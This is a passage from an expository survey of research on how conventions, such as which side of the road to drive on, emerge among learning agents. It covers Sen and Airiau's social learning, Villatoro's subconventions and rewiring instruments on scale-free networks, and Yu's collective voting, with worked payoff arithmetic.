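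|---|---|---|
| Yield to the left | yield | go |
| Yield to the right | go | yield |
| Always go | go | go |
| Always yield | yield | yield |

Drivers learn separate policies for cars on their left and cars on their right, so a driver who has learned to yield to cars on the left has learned nothing about cars on the right. Only the behaviour of other drivers links the two policies.

In the crossing example, a driver gets 2 for going first, 1 for yielding to a car that goes, 0 for a standoff and −1 for a near miss. Let *y* be the share of drivers who yield to a car on their left, and *z* the share who yield to a car on their right. When a driver has a car on the left, the other driver has a car on the right and so yields with probability *z*. Going earns 2*z* − (1 − *z*) = 3*z* − 1 on average and yielding earns 1 − *z*, so the advantage of going is 4*z* − 2. By the same argument, the advantage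 for a driver with a car on the right is 4*y* − 2.

Suppose that by chance 55 percent of drivers yield to the left and 50 percent yield to the right. The population might then develop like this:

| Yield to the left | Yield to the right | Advantage of going, car on left | Advantage of going, car on right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50% | 0 | 0.2 |
| 55% | 45% | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 70% | 30% | −0.8 | 0.8 |
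| 90% | 10% | −1.6 | 1.6 |

In the first row, drivers with a car on the right do slightly better by going, so fewer of them yield. Going then becomes riskier for drivers with a car on the left, so more of them yield, which in turn makes going safer for drivers with a car on the right. The drivers settle on yielding to the left because of a chance five-point difference at the start.

A population can also begin with most drivers yielding in both roles. If 60 percent yield to the left and 70 percent yield to the right, going is better than yielding in both roles, so both shares fall. But the advantage of going is 0.8 for drivers with a car on the left and only 0.4 for drivers with a car on the right, so yielding to the left declines faster and drops below half first. From then on, drivers with a car on the right do better by yielding, and the population moves to "yield to the right".

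Under either rule, a driver earns 1.5 on average. If drivers couldn't tell left from right and decided by tossing a coin, they would average 0.5.

### What each learner has to observe

In 2008, Mukherjee and colleagues described the learning algorithms in detail and compared them in the simpler game of choosing a side, with payoffs of 4 for a match and −1 for a mismatch.

The Q-learners work as in the four-driver example, with a step size of 0.1 and random exploration in 10 percent of encounters.

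*WoLF-PHC* stands for "Win or Learn Fast, policy hill climbing". It keeps the same estimates but adds a probability for each action, so an agent can settle on, say, driving right 70 percent of the time. After each encounter it raises the probability of the action with the higher estimate. The increase is smaller if the agent is "winning", meaning that by its own estimates its present probabilities would earn more than its average probabilities so far. Suppose the estimates are 2 for right and 1 for left, and the agent now drives right with probability 0.6, up from an average of 0.5. Its present probabilities would earn 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6 and its average probabilities 1.5, so it is winning and takes a small step. If it were losing, it would take a larger one. Against a single opponent in a game with two actions each, taking smaller steps when winning helps both players reach an equilibrium,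 but Mukherjee and colleagues point out that the guarantee may not carry over to a stream of different partners.

*Fictitious play* is the oldest of the three and requires the most information. The agent records how often its partners have chosen each action, uses those frequencies to predict the next partner's choice, and picks the action with the highest expected payoff. If six of ten partners drove on the right, it expects a payoff of 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 = 2 from driving on the right and 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 = 1 from driving on the left, so it chooses the right. It must therefore see what its partner did and know its own payoffs for every combination of actions.

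The three algorithms differed enormously in speed. An iteration here is one round in which every driver picks a partner and updates once:

| Learner | What it must observe | Iterations until agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | its own reward | about 100 |
| WoLF-PHC | its own reward | about 1,000 |
| Fictitious play | its partner's action, plus its own payoff matrix | about 50,000 |

The most informed learner was thus the slowest by a factor of 500. WoLF-PHC probably lags behind Q-learning because it shifts its probabilities gradually, while a Q-learner changes sides as soon as one estimate overtakes the other. The slowness of fictitious play is harder to explain. Long memory could be the cause if the agents kept a plain count of past actions, which gives old observations as much weight as new ones. Full memories also hindered Shoham and Tennenholtz's agents. But Mukherjee and colleagues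 list a learning rate of 0.1 for fictitious play too, which suggests that old observations fade quickly. If so, memory can't explain the slowness, and Mukherjee and colleagues offer no other explanation.

Some inertia helps, as it did for Delgado's agents. In *The Complex Evolution of a Simple Traffic Convention*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2004) simulated drivers choosing a side of the road and found that habit often helped the population reach or keep a convention.

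With 225 drivers, 100 iterations amount to 22,500 encounters. Shoham and Tennenholtz's 100 agents, which used a simple switching rule, usually reached 85 percent agreement within 800 encounters. The comparison is loose because the populations differ in size and the Q-learners had to meet a much stricter standard of success. Even so, general-purpose learning is evidently slower than the switching rule in a game this simple.

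### Drivers on a grid

In the original model, any driver could meet any other. Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau, in *Norm emergence in spatially constrained interactions* (2007), placed 225 drivers on a 15 by 15 grid and let each meet only those within a distance *D*. The grid was a torus, with opposite edges joined, so no driver sat in a corner. All drivers used WoLF-PHC, and the researchers averaged their results over 50 runs.

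Sen and Airiau considered a convention to have emerged when the average payoff reached 3.5. Random choices earn 1.5, since half the meetings match. Perfect agreement would earn 4, but a population that keeps exploring can't reach that. If a driver picks a side at random in 10 percent of encounters, it drives on its preferred side 95 percent of the time, and two drivers with the same preference match with probability 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905. Their average payoff is then 4 × 0.905 − 0.095 = 3.525. A single dissenter among the 225 would lower the average to about 3.49. So for learners that explore at this rate, a threshold of 3.5 requires practically everyone to agree, whereas Delgado's T90% allowed a tenth of the population to disagree.

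Drivers agreed soonest when their neighbourhoods were smallest. At iteration 480 of one run, many more drivers had settled with *D* = 1 than with *D* = 15. Mukherjee and colleagues had expected that small neighbourhoods might let different conventions take hold in different parts of the grid, and that the conflict would then take a long time to resolve. They attribute the faster agreement to repetition. A driver with four neighbours meets the same few drivers repeatedly, so each has more influence on the others and fewer different behaviours to adapt to. Local links had the opposite effect in Delgado's ring lattices, where they slowed agreement.

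How small the neighbourhoods were is less clear than it should be. The paper measures distance as the number of steps along rows and columns, but its formula for the number of neighbours, (*D* + 1)² − 1, doesn't fit that measure, and some of the numbers in its text don't fit the formula:

| Distance *D* | Neighbours by the 2007 formula | Neighbours given in the text | Neighbours by the stated distance measure |
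|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 35 | 35 | 60 |
| 10 | 120 | 99 | 184 |
| 15 | 255 | everyone | 224 (everyone) |

In 2008 the researchers replaced the formula with a correct recurrence, in which each extra step of distance adds 4*D* neighbours, but they still repeated the figures of 35 and 99. (On this torus the recurrence holds up to *D* = 7, after which the neighbourhood wraps round onto itself.) If the program used the stated distance measure, the experiment compared drivers who had 4 neighbours with drivers who had 60 or more, with no sizes in between. That would explain why the 2008 graphs show one curve for *D* = 1 and a single shared curve for 5, 10 and 15.

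Mukherjee and colleagues also tried a weaker form of locality, in which a driver could meet anyone in the neighbourhood but chose each partner with probability inversely proportional to distance. Drivers then reached agreement at a speed between those of the smallest and the larger neighbourhoods, whatever the value of *D*. The geometry makes this plausible. For distances up to seven, there are 4*k* drivers at distance *k*, each with a weight of 1/*k*, so every distance in that range is equally likely. With the whole grid in reach, about 10 percent of a driver's chosen partners are immediate neighbours, compared with just under 2 percent under uniform choice and 100 percent when *D* = 1.

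### Drivers who never learn

In a neutral game, the population settled on left and right about equally often. The researchers then replaced a few learners with *fixed-strategy agents*, which always drive on the same side. With *D* = 5, one driver who always kept right did not change how quickly the population agreed. Two sped up agreement, three had about the same effect as two, and four, less than 2 percent of the population, sped it up further.

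One fixed driver has little effect because few learners meet it often. A learner with 60 neighbours, one of them the fixed driver, would choose it as a partner once in 60 iterations on average. The researchers placed two fixed drivers so far apart that no learner had both as neighbours, so the gain from the second must have spread through the learners in between. It is unclear why the third added so little, and Mukherjee and colleagues said they could not yet predict how the speed of convergence depends on the number of fixed drivers.

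A few fixed drivers on the same side also make that side more likely to become the convention. When the researchers included one driver who always kept right and one who always kept left, they expected two local conventions. But all the learners agreed on a single side in every run, and each side won equally often. Even learners right next to the fixed driver on the losing side followed the majority, because doing so earned more on average. If one of a learner's four neighbours always drives on the left and the other three have settled on the right, driving on the right earns the learner an average of 0.75 × 4 − 0.25 = 2.75, while driving on the left earns 0.25 × 4 − 0.75 = 0.25. Fixed drivers would have to make up more than half of a learner's meetings to keep it on the losing side.

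The same arithmetic applies to groups that rarely meet. Sen and Airiau included multiple social groups in their 2007 experiments, and two populations that interacted infrequently could develop different conventions. If one group drives on the right and the other on the left, and a driver meets a member of the other group in a share *r* of encounters, keeping to the group's own side earns 4 − 5*r* and switching earns 5*r* − 1. Nobody gains by switching as long as *r* is below one half, so separate conventions, once they exist, can survive a good deal of contact. But each driver earns less than under a common convention, for example 3 instead of 4 at *r* = 0.2.

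Separate conventions are harder to establish in the first place. While both groups are still undecided, if one convention gains a lead by chance in one group, even modest contact pushes the other group toward it. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore expected different conventions to coexist only where populations are sufficiently isolated. Villatoro found on scale-free networks that the shape of a single network can provide enough isolation, even without separate groups.

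### Mixed populations

The designers of an open system can't count on every agent using the same algorithm. In the 2008 experiments, each driver drew its algorithm at random from two or three candidates:

| Population | Iterations until agreement |
|---|---|
| Q-learning and WoLF-PHC | about 500 |
| Q-learning and fictitious play | about 500 |
| WoLF-PHC and fictitious play | about 2,000 |

Each mixed population converged at a speed between those of its two learning algorithms used alone. A population of fictitious players needed about 50,000 iterations, and replacing half of them with Q-learners cut that by a factor of 100. The fast learners probably settle first and then act much like fixed-strategy agents, which gives the slow learners a consistent majority to observe.

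With all three algorithms present, the time was between those of the two slowest pairs, and neighbourhood size no longer had a measurable effect. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that this is because a driver in a mixed population is less likely to have a neighbour with the same algorithm. The pattern was the same when a quarter of the drivers used Shoham and Tennenholtz's switching rule with a memory of 25 plays. So the advantage of small neighbourhoods found in the 2007 study seems to depend on all drivers learning in similar ways.

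### A model that can be solved

Simulations can miss rare outcomes, so Brooks, Iba and Sen simplified the learner in *Modeling the Emergence and Convergence of Norms* (2011) until they could calculate the results. Each driver has one number, *p*, its probability of driving on the right. A match raises the driver's probability of repeating its action by a fixed amount *x*, and a mismatch lowers it by the same amount.

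The driver moves by *x* towards what its partner did, whether the encounter succeeds or fails. In effect, it follows its recent partners, as agents do under Delgado's switching rule.

In a short companion paper, *Modeling the emergence of norms*, everyone pairs up at every step. If the average of *p* over the population is *p̄*, then the average moves by *x*(2*p̄* − 1) per step, which leads to

*p̄(t)* = ½ + (1 + 2*x*)*ᵗ* (*p̄(0)* − ½)

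The distance from an even split grows by a constant percentage each step, which is 2 percent when *x* = 0.01. At that rate, a population that starts at 0.55 needs about 105 steps to reach 0.9, and one that starts at 0.75 needs about 24. In simulations with 100 drivers, the formula was accurate up to about 0.9. After that it predicts agreement too soon, because drivers whose *p* has reached 1 can't increase it further.

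The formula fails for a population that starts at exactly one half, since it predicts no movement at all. There the outcome depends on chance, so the longer paper follows single encounters. Let *P(p̄)* be the probability that everyone ends up on the right when the present average is *p̄*. In the next encounter both drivers choose right with probability *p̄*², which raises the average by 2*x*/*n* in a population of *n*. They both choose left with probability (1 − *p̄*)², which lowers it by as much. If they clash, the two changes cancel. So

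*P(p̄)* = *p̄*² *P*(*p̄* + 2*x*/*n*) + 2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) *P(p̄)* + (1 − *p̄*)² *P*(*p̄* − 2*x*/*n*)

with *P*(0) = 0 and *P*(1) = 1. There is one such equation for each possible average, and a computer can solve them all together in a fraction of the time that simulations take. The expected waiting time obeys the same equation with 1 added for the present encounter. Brooks and colleagues compared the solutions with the averages of 100,000 simulations for each starting point. The predictions of which side would win were almost perfect, and the predicted times were good approximations.

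The equations also predict how the average waiting time grows with population size. From an even start with *x* = 0.01, it is about 13,000 encounters for 100 drivers and 160,000 for 1,000, so the number of encounters per driver rises only from about 260 to 320. The total grows as *N* log *N*, the same rate Delgado found in complete networks with a quite different learner.

Brooks and colleagues report that both sides have at least a 1 percent chance of winning when the starting average is between 0.4 and 0.6. But for *x* = 0.01 and 100 drivers, their own equation gives a range of only about 0.488 to 0.512. They contrast the wider range with one of 0.49 to 0.51 for a second learning rule, in which drivers with weak preferences make smaller changes, and take the difference as support for the model. The equations, however, give nearly the same range for both rules.

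They also proved that under both rules the population can settle only with everyone on the left or everyone on the right. The proof is by contradiction. If some other set of arrangements could trap the population for good, some arrangement in that set would have the lowest average *p*. If two drivers in that arrangement can both choose left, and at least one of them has room to move further left, one encounter can lower the average, which is a contradiction. Otherwise, every driver is completely committed, some to the left and some to the right. When two opposed drivers meet, they clash and both become a little less certain. This leaves the average unchanged but makes a further drop possible, which is again a contradiction. The population is therefore certain to agree eventually, though the proof gives no limit on how long that takes.

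Agreement can take much longer when drivers start with different leanings. When half the population started at 0.5 + σ and half at 0.5 − σ, a larger σ slowed agreement considerably but did not change which side tended to win. A lopsided split, such as 20 drivers at 0.9 and 80 at 0.4, could change both the speed and the likely winner, even though the average was still 0.5. The solvable model could not predict these cases without detailed information about the distribution of leanings. Mukherjee, Sen and Airiau likewise warn in *Norm emergence with biased agents* that existing preferences may hinder or even prevent a convention.

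### How much the assumptions matter

The social learning framework gives every agent knowledge of the payoff matrix, but only fictitious play uses it. Q-learners and WoLF-PHC agents reached a convention from their rewards alone, and did so faster.

Anonymity matters more because it prevents pairs of drivers from making private arrangements. Two drivers who recognised each other could take turns at their crossing, and each would earn the same 1.5 as under a general rule. In a population of 225, every driver could have 224 such arrangements without any common convention. Because the agents can't tell partners apart, every encounter counts as evidence about drivers in general, and whatever they learn has to work with everyone. Grueneisen and Tomasello (2019) note that people commonly handle situations like the crossing by following rules known throughout a community.

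People do keep track of partners, however, and still arrive at shared conventions. In *Generalizing meanings from partners to populations* (2020), participants in small networks played a series of communication games with each of their neighbours in turn. Pairs first formed their own conventions, and participants gradually carried these over to later partners as the network converged. So a population-wide convention doesn't require anonymity, provided that learners generalise from one partner to the next. Sen and Airiau's agents generalise completely from the start because they are programmed without any way to tell partners apart.

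The model treats precedent in a similar way. In the earlier studies that Mukherjee and colleagues cite, agents could mostly observe a large part of the interactions between others. Agents in social learning lack that information, but conventions still emerge. For Lewis, though, relying on precedent also meant seeing that a new situation resembles an old one. The simulated drivers don't have to do this, because every crossing is the same game and each driver knows which of the two roles it has. Real drivers would have to work out whether a roundabout or a car park counts as a crossing, and they could disagree even if they had all learned "yield to the left".

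The population is also fixed, with no agents joining or leaving. *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems* (2020) presents a framework in which agents may enter and leave and conventions may change with the environment, and contrasts this with previous approaches. Inexperienced newcomers would act at random at first, much as new agents did in Walker and Wooldridge's simulation. The results with fixed-strategy agents suggest that a settled majority could absorb a few newcomers at a time, but none of the grid experiments tested this.

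Sen and Airiau model the crossing as a stage game, in which each driver chooses once per encounter. *Social Learning for Sequential Driving Dilemmas* extends the framework to encounters that last many steps, with self-driving cars that learn at a junction without traffic lights and on a highway.

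## Villatoro: local conventions that block a global one, and ways to dissolve them

On Sen and Airiau's grid, every learner ended up on the same side of the road, even a learner next to a driver who always used the other side. Daniel Villatoro, who worked with Sen and Jordi Sabater-Mir, found networks on which most similar learners settle on one side but a few small groups settle on the other. The disagreement can last more than a million time steps. Villatoro and colleagues traced these subconventions to particular patterns of links and gave the agents two ways to break them up.

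Finding local conventions took a stricter test than T90%. In *Social Instruments for Robust Convention Emergence* (2011), Villatoro, Sabater-Mir and Sen required 100 percent agreement, arguing that a convention must by definition cover the whole population, though Lewis allowed for exceptions. The stricter test also had a practical basis in an earlier paper by Villatoro, Sen and Sabater-Mir, *Topology and memory effect on convention emergence* (2009), which showed that under some rewards and on some networks, a population that had passed 90 percent agreement could still swing back to the other convention.

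The test has to use the action each agent rates highest, not the one it plays. These agents choose at random in 25 percent of encounters, so one play in eight goes against their preference. If the test used plays, 100 agents in perfect agreement would pass it only about once in 600,000 rounds.

### A reward that depends on the past

Agents in Delgado's model look back at old payoffs to choose an action, but the payoff of an encounter depends only on what the two players do in it. Villatoro and colleagues made the payoff itself depend on past actions, because they reasoned that societies judge people on their record as well as on their latest act.

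Each agent remembers its own last few actions. When agents 1 and 2 meet, the program pools their two memories and finds the majority action, choosing at random if there is a tie. If agent 1 has just played the majority action, its reward is

*r*₁ = *m*₁ / (*m*₁ + *m*₂)

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the number of times that action appears in each agent's memory. If it has played the other action, it gets nothing. With a memory of five plays, a driver who now keeps right might earn the following:

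| Own memory | Partner's memory | Majority | Reward for driving right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 right | 5 right | right, 10 to 0 | 5/10 = 0.5 |
| 5 right | 1 right, 4 left | right, 6 to 4 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| 1 right, 4 left | 5 right | right, 6 to 4 | 1/6 = 0.17 |
| 5 right | 5 left | tie | 1 or 0, on average 0.5 |

A driver with a long right-hand record gains more from meeting a recent convert than the convert does, which is the social pressure that Villatoro and colleagues wanted. In a tie, two drivers with opposite habits earn 0.5 each on average, exactly as much as two drivers who agree, whereas in the ordinary matching game a clash leaves each driver 2 points worse off than a match. A driver with a purely right-hand record would also get nothing by trying the left, because *m*₁ for that side is 0. This reward therefore removes much of the incentive to settle a disagreement.

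Agents learned from these rewards by Q-learning. With 100 agents, longer memories slowed agreement on every network, and more so on scale-free networks than on ring lattices. An earlier version of the model, in *Effects of interaction history and network topology on rate of convention emergence* by Villatoro, Malone and Sen, gave a similar result with a 90 percent threshold and a reward that both players received whatever they had just done. The paper also shows a single run on a ring lattice with a memory of 150 plays, in which the population first leaned towards one action, then wavered, and finally settled on the other.

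Villatoro and colleagues attribute the delay to longer memories making rewards smaller, but inertia is a more likely cause. Three new plays are enough to change the majority in a memory of five, but a memory of 150 needs 76. The agents also start with random memories, and a longer one takes longer to clear. Rewards don't shrink with memory length under the formula because each reward is a share, so two drivers in full agreement get 5/10 with a memory of five and 150/300 with a memory of 150. Even if all rewards did shrink in proportion, a Q-learner that starts with its estimates at 0 would make the same choices, since it only compares one estimate with the other.

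### Who learns from an encounter

The 2009 experiments covered four kinds of network: the complete network, the ring lattice, the scale-free network and what Villatoro and colleagues call *fully connected stars*. In the last of these, a few hubs all link to each other, and each hub has its own *leaves*, agents linked only to that hub. They compare this network to a community of researchers who all know each other and whose students know only their own supervisor.

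On the ring lattice, agents reached agreement sooner as neighbourhoods grew, up to about 30 neighbours for 100 agents. Beyond that, larger neighbourhoods hardly helped. This fits well with the lattice's diameter, which falls from 10 with ten neighbours to 4 with thirty and can't fall much further.

Villatoro and colleagues also varied who learns. In each time step, every agent picks a neighbour to play with, and either both players learn from the encounter or only the one who picked does. When both learned, agreement came sooner on complete networks and on rings with large neighbourhoods, as one would expect from twice as many lessons, but later on rings with small neighbourhoods. On scale-free networks and fully connected stars, populations in which both players learned did not reach a single convention. Instead, stable subconventions existed side by side, which the researchers had not seen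 in their earlier work on conventions.

### How a small group holds out

Take a hub with three leaves. The hub and its leaves drive on the left, and the hub's one other link leads to an agent in the right-hand majority, which has four more neighbours on the right. In the ordinary matching game, with 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, and with every link used equally often, their average payoffs are:

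| Agent | Neighbours on the left | Neighbours on the right | Payoff for driving left | Payoff for driving right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each leaf | 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Hub | 3 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Outside agent | 1 | 5 − 1 = 4 | −0.6 | 0.6 |

No agent in the group gains by switching. The hub has three links inside the group and one outside, so it does better by keeping the group's convention. The three leaves keep the hub from switching, as a majority of fixed drivers would have done on Sen's grid, although the leaves are also learning.

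If all four drivers moved to the right together, the hub's payoff would rise from 0.5 to 1 and the leaves would still get 1. But the leaves have no reason to move first, because they meet only the hub and already coordinate with it every time. The hub is the only one of the four that ever fails to coordinate, and if it moved first, it would average −0.5 until the leaves followed.

The rule about who learns matters because each of the three leaves can only pick the hub, and does so in every time step. The hub picks a leaf three times out of four and the outside agent otherwise. If the outside agent is also a hub with three leaves, as in Villatoro and colleagues' example, each hub has 4.25 encounters per step on average, and only 0.5 of them, or about 12 percent, are with the other hub. If only the agent that picks its partner learns, the hub learns nothing from the encounters its leaves start,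 and 25 percent of the encounters it does learn from are with the other hub.

That difference grows when the hub needs several such lessons in a row. Under the history-based reward, a hub switches only after repeated meetings with the other hub in which the tie goes against it, without its leaves intervening. It must also happen to try the other action in some of those meetings. If switching takes five meetings, and we ignore the need to experiment, the chance that the next five lessons are all of this kind is about 1 in 33,000 if only one player learns and 1 in 1.4 million if both do. These figures are only illustrative, but they show how a deadlock that eventually breaks when one player learns can look permanent when both do.

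Villatoro and colleagues tried to dissolve subconventions by multiplying each reward by the partner's number of links, so that a meeting with a four-link hub counted four times as much as a meeting with a leaf. This sped up agreement on scale-free networks. On fully connected stars, it helped only when one player learned. When both did, the subconventions persisted, because the hubs there have about the same number of links, so no hub's meetings count much more than another's.

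### Weak and strong frontiers

Subconventions also form on ring lattices, but they do not last. If each driver has two neighbours on each side, a driver at the edge of a left-hand bloc has two neighbours who drive on the left and two who drive on the right. Both choices give the same payoff, so the driver's choice is down to chance, and the boundary of the bloc moves at random, as it did on Baronchelli's ring.

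Villatoro and colleagues based their definition of a frontier on this contrast. They call an agent *strong* if more of its neighbours share its convention than oppose it, *weak* if fewer do, and *in equilibrium* if the numbers are equal. On irregular networks such as scale-free ones, two agents with different conventions form a frontier if both are strong, like the two hubs. On regular networks, at least one of the two must be in equilibrium, and all of that agent's neighbours must be strong. Taken literally, the condition for regular networks excludes even a simple boundary between two blocs, because the two agents facing each other are both in equilibrium. It presumably refers only to neighbours on the agent's own side.

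To see what the lasting hold-outs had in common, the researchers examined networks at the point where agreement had stopped growing. They found two patterns, which they call *self-reinforcing substructures*:

- A *claw* is an agent with several dependants that reach the rest of the network only through it. The hub with three leaves is the simplest kind. A dependant can also have dependants of its own.
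- A *caterpillar* is a chain of agents with leaves or claws hanging from its members. A member of the chain can disagree with the next one along and still have most of its neighbours on its side.

In the published definition of a claw, the central agent has *fewer* dependants than links to the rest of the network. This must be a slip, since the example has three dependants and one outside link, and an agent with fewer dependants than outside links would have good reason to switch to the convention of the rest of the network.

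Such patterns are common on these scale-free networks because of how the networks grow. Villatoro's fullest description of the experiments is in the doctoral thesis *Social Norms for Self-Policing Multi-agent Systems and Virtual Societies* (Villatoro Segura, 2011). Villatoro added agents one at a time, linking each to a single agent already in the network. The result is a tree, a network without loops, in which about two-thirds of the agents are leaves, with only one link each. In a tree, an agent's dependants can reach the majority only through that agent.

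Around 99 percent of the scale-free networks failed to reach full agreement within a million time steps, whether agents used the history-based reward, ordinary payoffs with Q-learning, or the switching rule that Delgado used. The history-based reward may make a deadlock firmer, but deadlocks evidently occur without it. Villatoro and colleagues also use these substructures to explain why scale-free networks quickly reach 90 percent agreement, the level Delgado measured, but are slow to reach full agreement.

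But they report that only 74 percent of the networks contained a self-reinforcing substructure. If both figures refer to the same networks, about a quarter got stuck for some other reason. The 74 percent also looks low for trees of this kind, since a tree with 100 agents almost always has an agent linked to more leaves than non-leaves. The count may have used a narrower definition or different networks.

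Later simulations of social learning showed the same division between networks. A convention formed every time on random, complete and ring networks, while distinct subconventions remained stable on scale-free ones. The result for random networks is a little surprising, because Villatoro and colleagues say that claws and caterpillars also occur in them. The result may depend on how many links each agent has, since an agent with many links is unlikely to have mostly leaves as neighbours.

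Another experiment in the thesis shows how much the leaves matter. Villatoro Segura fixed some agents on one side, as Sen and colleagues had done, but varied their position in a scale-free network. When up to 45 percent of the population was fixed, the others adopted that side fastest if the fixed agents were hubs. At 65 and 75 percent, fixing the leaves worked better. Two-thirds of the agents are leaves, so fixing 65 percent of the population covers nearly all of them, and no hub then has leaves that can keep it on the other side. But it worked best to fix those agents inside self-reinforcing substructures that lay on the most routes between other agents.

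### Changing one's neighbours

Villatoro and colleagues assumed that agents could not change their rewards, so they gave them tools, called *social instruments*, for changing their links or observing agents beyond their neighbors. An agent can use a social instrument without anyone's help, and the effect on the population grows as more agents use it.

*Rewiring* works in three steps:

1. An agent counts its failed encounters with each neighbour.
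2. When the count for one neighbour passes a set tolerance, the agent cuts that link.
3. It links to someone else instead.

There are three ways of choosing the new neighbour:

| Method | New neighbour | Information needed |
|---|---|---|
| Random rewiring | anyone in the population | none |
| Neighbour's advice | an agent with the same preference, recommended by a neighbour who also shares it | the preferences of neighbours and of their neighbours |
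| Global advice | a random agent with the same preference, chosen by the system | everyone's preference |

If no neighbour can recommend anyone suitable, the agent rewires at random. Global advice served as a benchmark, because no one in a decentralised system knows everybody's preference. Agents agreed fastest with global advice, but neighbour's advice also did well, and better than random rewiring.

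Rewiring greatly sped up agreement on scale-free networks. In the runs plotted in the thesis, with tolerances up to 4,000 failures, populations agreed within about 80,000 steps. Without rewiring, almost none had agreed within a million. Rewiring also worked well on ring lattices with ten neighbours, but it was slower with thirty, because an agent surrounded by the other convention has to replace its links one at a time.

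A low tolerance can lead agents to cut good links, because their own exploration causes some failures. Two Q-learners with the same preference fail to match in 22 percent of their encounters, since each plays against its preference one time in eight, while two with opposite preferences fail in 78 percent. At a tolerance of 500 failures, a bad link therefore lasts about 640 encounters and a good one about 2,300. The published rule does not provide for resetting the count, so agents would eventually cut their good links as well.

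### Observing others

*Observation* leaves the network as it is. In each time step an agent has a certain probability of looking at the latest choices of up to ten others. It finds the majority among them and reinforces that action in its own estimates, as if it had done well with it. It sees only what the others did, not what they earned. The three variants differ in whom it looks at:

- In *random observation*, it looks at agents drawn from the whole population.
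- In *local observation*, it looks at its own neighbours.
- In *random focal observation*, it looks at one random agent and that agent's neighbours.

Random and random focal observation were about equally effective, and local observation was clearly worse. The hub with three leaves shows why. It already knows from playing with its neighbours that three keep left and one keeps right, so looking at them tells it nothing new. But if 90 percent of the population keeps right and the hub looks at ten random agents, it will find a majority on the right more than 99 percent of the time.

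Even a small probability of observing greatly reduced the time to agreement for both kinds of Q-learner, with the largest effect on networks of large diameter. Observation is less reliable early on. When only 55 percent of agents keep right, a sample of ten identifies keeping right as the majority choice about 62 percent of the time, if a coin flip decides ties. Observation can still help at that stage because the sample isn't limited to one part of the network.

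Agents that used Delgado's switching rule did worse the more they observed. Villatoro Segura attributes this to the rule's lack of random exploration. The majority an agent observes can make it abandon a convention it has already reached, and without exploration it can't return quickly. So whether observation helps depends on how the agents learn.

### Breaking up the structure that holds out

Simple rewiring starts after a fixed number of failures, whatever caused them. The combined instrument uses observation to decide when to rewire:

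1. An agent looks at its neighbours' latest choices.
2. It checks whether it is at a frontier, by the definition for its type of network.
3. If it is, it cuts a link to another member of its self-reinforcing substructure and links to a random agent instead.

Unlike simple rewiring, where failures accumulate on the link to the other side, this method cuts a link *inside* the substructure. Suppose the left-hand hub drops one of its three leaves and links to a random agent who drives on the right. It now has two neighbours on each side and no reason to prefer either. If it replaces a second leaf in the same way, it has one neighbour on the left and three on the right, and driving on the right earns 0.5 instead of −0.5.

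The description leaves open what happens to a leaf when its hub drops it. The leaf has no links left unless the program lets it move instead. The description also leaves open how an agent learns whether its opponent is strong. An agent can tell from its neighbours' choices whether it is strong itself, but to judge its opponent it also needs to know what the opponent's neighbours are doing.

On scale-free networks, the combined instrument brought full agreement sooner than simple rewiring but required more rewiring. Villatoro, Sabater-Mir and Sen (2011), in *Social Instruments for Convention Emergence*, report that convergence time improved by 43 percent, averaged over different tolerances. On ring lattices the combined instrument was no faster, but at low tolerances it needed as few as half the link changes. It probably avoided many of the needless cuts between agents who already agreed.

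### What rewiring costs

A hub that cuts its link to the majority no longer has failed interactions. Its payoff rises from 0.5 to 1 while it keeps its convention, the same gain it would get if its whole group joined the majority. Rewiring can therefore end a disagreement by removing the contact through which either side could have persuaded the other. Both kinds of advice encourage this because they steer agents towards others who already share their convention.

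The risk is acute on a tree, because every link is the only connection between the two parts of the network it joins. If the outside agent cuts the link first and finds a new neighbour within the majority, the left-hand group is disconnected from the rest of the network. If the hub cuts it first and asks its dependants to recommend a new neighbour, the result depends on whether they have other neighbours. Plain leaves have none, so the hub links to a random agent, who will most likely be outside the group. But a dependant with leaves of its own can recommend one of them, and that also leaves the group disconnected.

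The simulations produced such splits. Scale-free networks always split into more than one piece with random rewiring and with global advice, and neighbour's advice produced slightly more pieces, most of them small. Ring lattices with ten neighbours also broke up, though those with thirty stayed whole at some tolerances. A run counted as successful only if everyone preferred the same action, so the pieces had to match by the end. But a piece that breaks away with its own convention can come to match the others only by chance or by linking up again later. Otherwise, its members will do well among themselves but clash with everyone else as soon as they have to meet.

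Rewiring also requires abilities that agents lack in Sen's framework. An agent must be able to tell its neighbours apart to count failures on each link, and it must be free to choose its neighbours. Members of an online network can drop one contact and add another, but drivers can't choose whom they meet at a crossing. Villatoro Segura justifies the ring lattice by the orderly layout of systems such as sensor networks, where position and hardware may well fix the links. Agents in such systems could still observe others, provided they can see beyond their own neighbours.

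## Yu: learning from all neighbours at once

Sen's and Villatoro's agents play with one partner at a time and learn from that encounter alone. Chao Yu, then at the University of Wollongong in Australia, thought this too simple, because people often seek several opinions before they decide. In *Emergence of Social Norms through Collective Learning in Networked Agent Societies* (2013), Yu, Zhang and colleagues therefore let each agent play with all its neighbours at every step and choose its action by a vote. On a small-world network, these agents reached 90 percent agreement in 7 steps, compared with 33 for agents that met one neighbour per step. But they also had about twelve times as many encounters per step, so it is hard to say how much the vote itself contributed.

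### One vote per neighbour

Each agent keeps a separate set of estimates for every neighbour. One step goes as follows:

1. For each neighbour *j*, the agent looks up the action with the highest estimate. This is its recommendation for *j*.
2. It combines the recommendations into one action.
3. It plays that action with all its neighbours and receives a reward from each.
4. It updates the estimate of that action for each neighbour separately.

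The neighbours don't actually recommend anything. Each recommendation is the agent's own view of what works with that neighbour. With Q-learning, the update after a reward *r*ⱼ from neighbour *j* is

*Q*ⱼ*(a)* ← *Q*ⱼ*(a)* + α [*r*ⱼ − *Q*ⱼ*(a)*]

with α = 0.1. To combine the recommendations, the agent gives each action *a* a score

*p(a)* = Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *I*ⱼ*(a)*

where *I*ⱼ*(a)* is 1 if *a* is the recommendation for *j* and 0 if it isn't. It then plays the action with the highest score. Yu and colleagues tried three kinds of weight *w*ⱼ:

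- In *majority voting*, every neighbour has a weight of 1.
- In *structure-based* voting, a neighbour's weight is proportional to its number of links, so hubs count for more.
- In *performance-based* voting, the weight moves towards 1 after a successful encounter with that neighbour and towards 0 after a failure.
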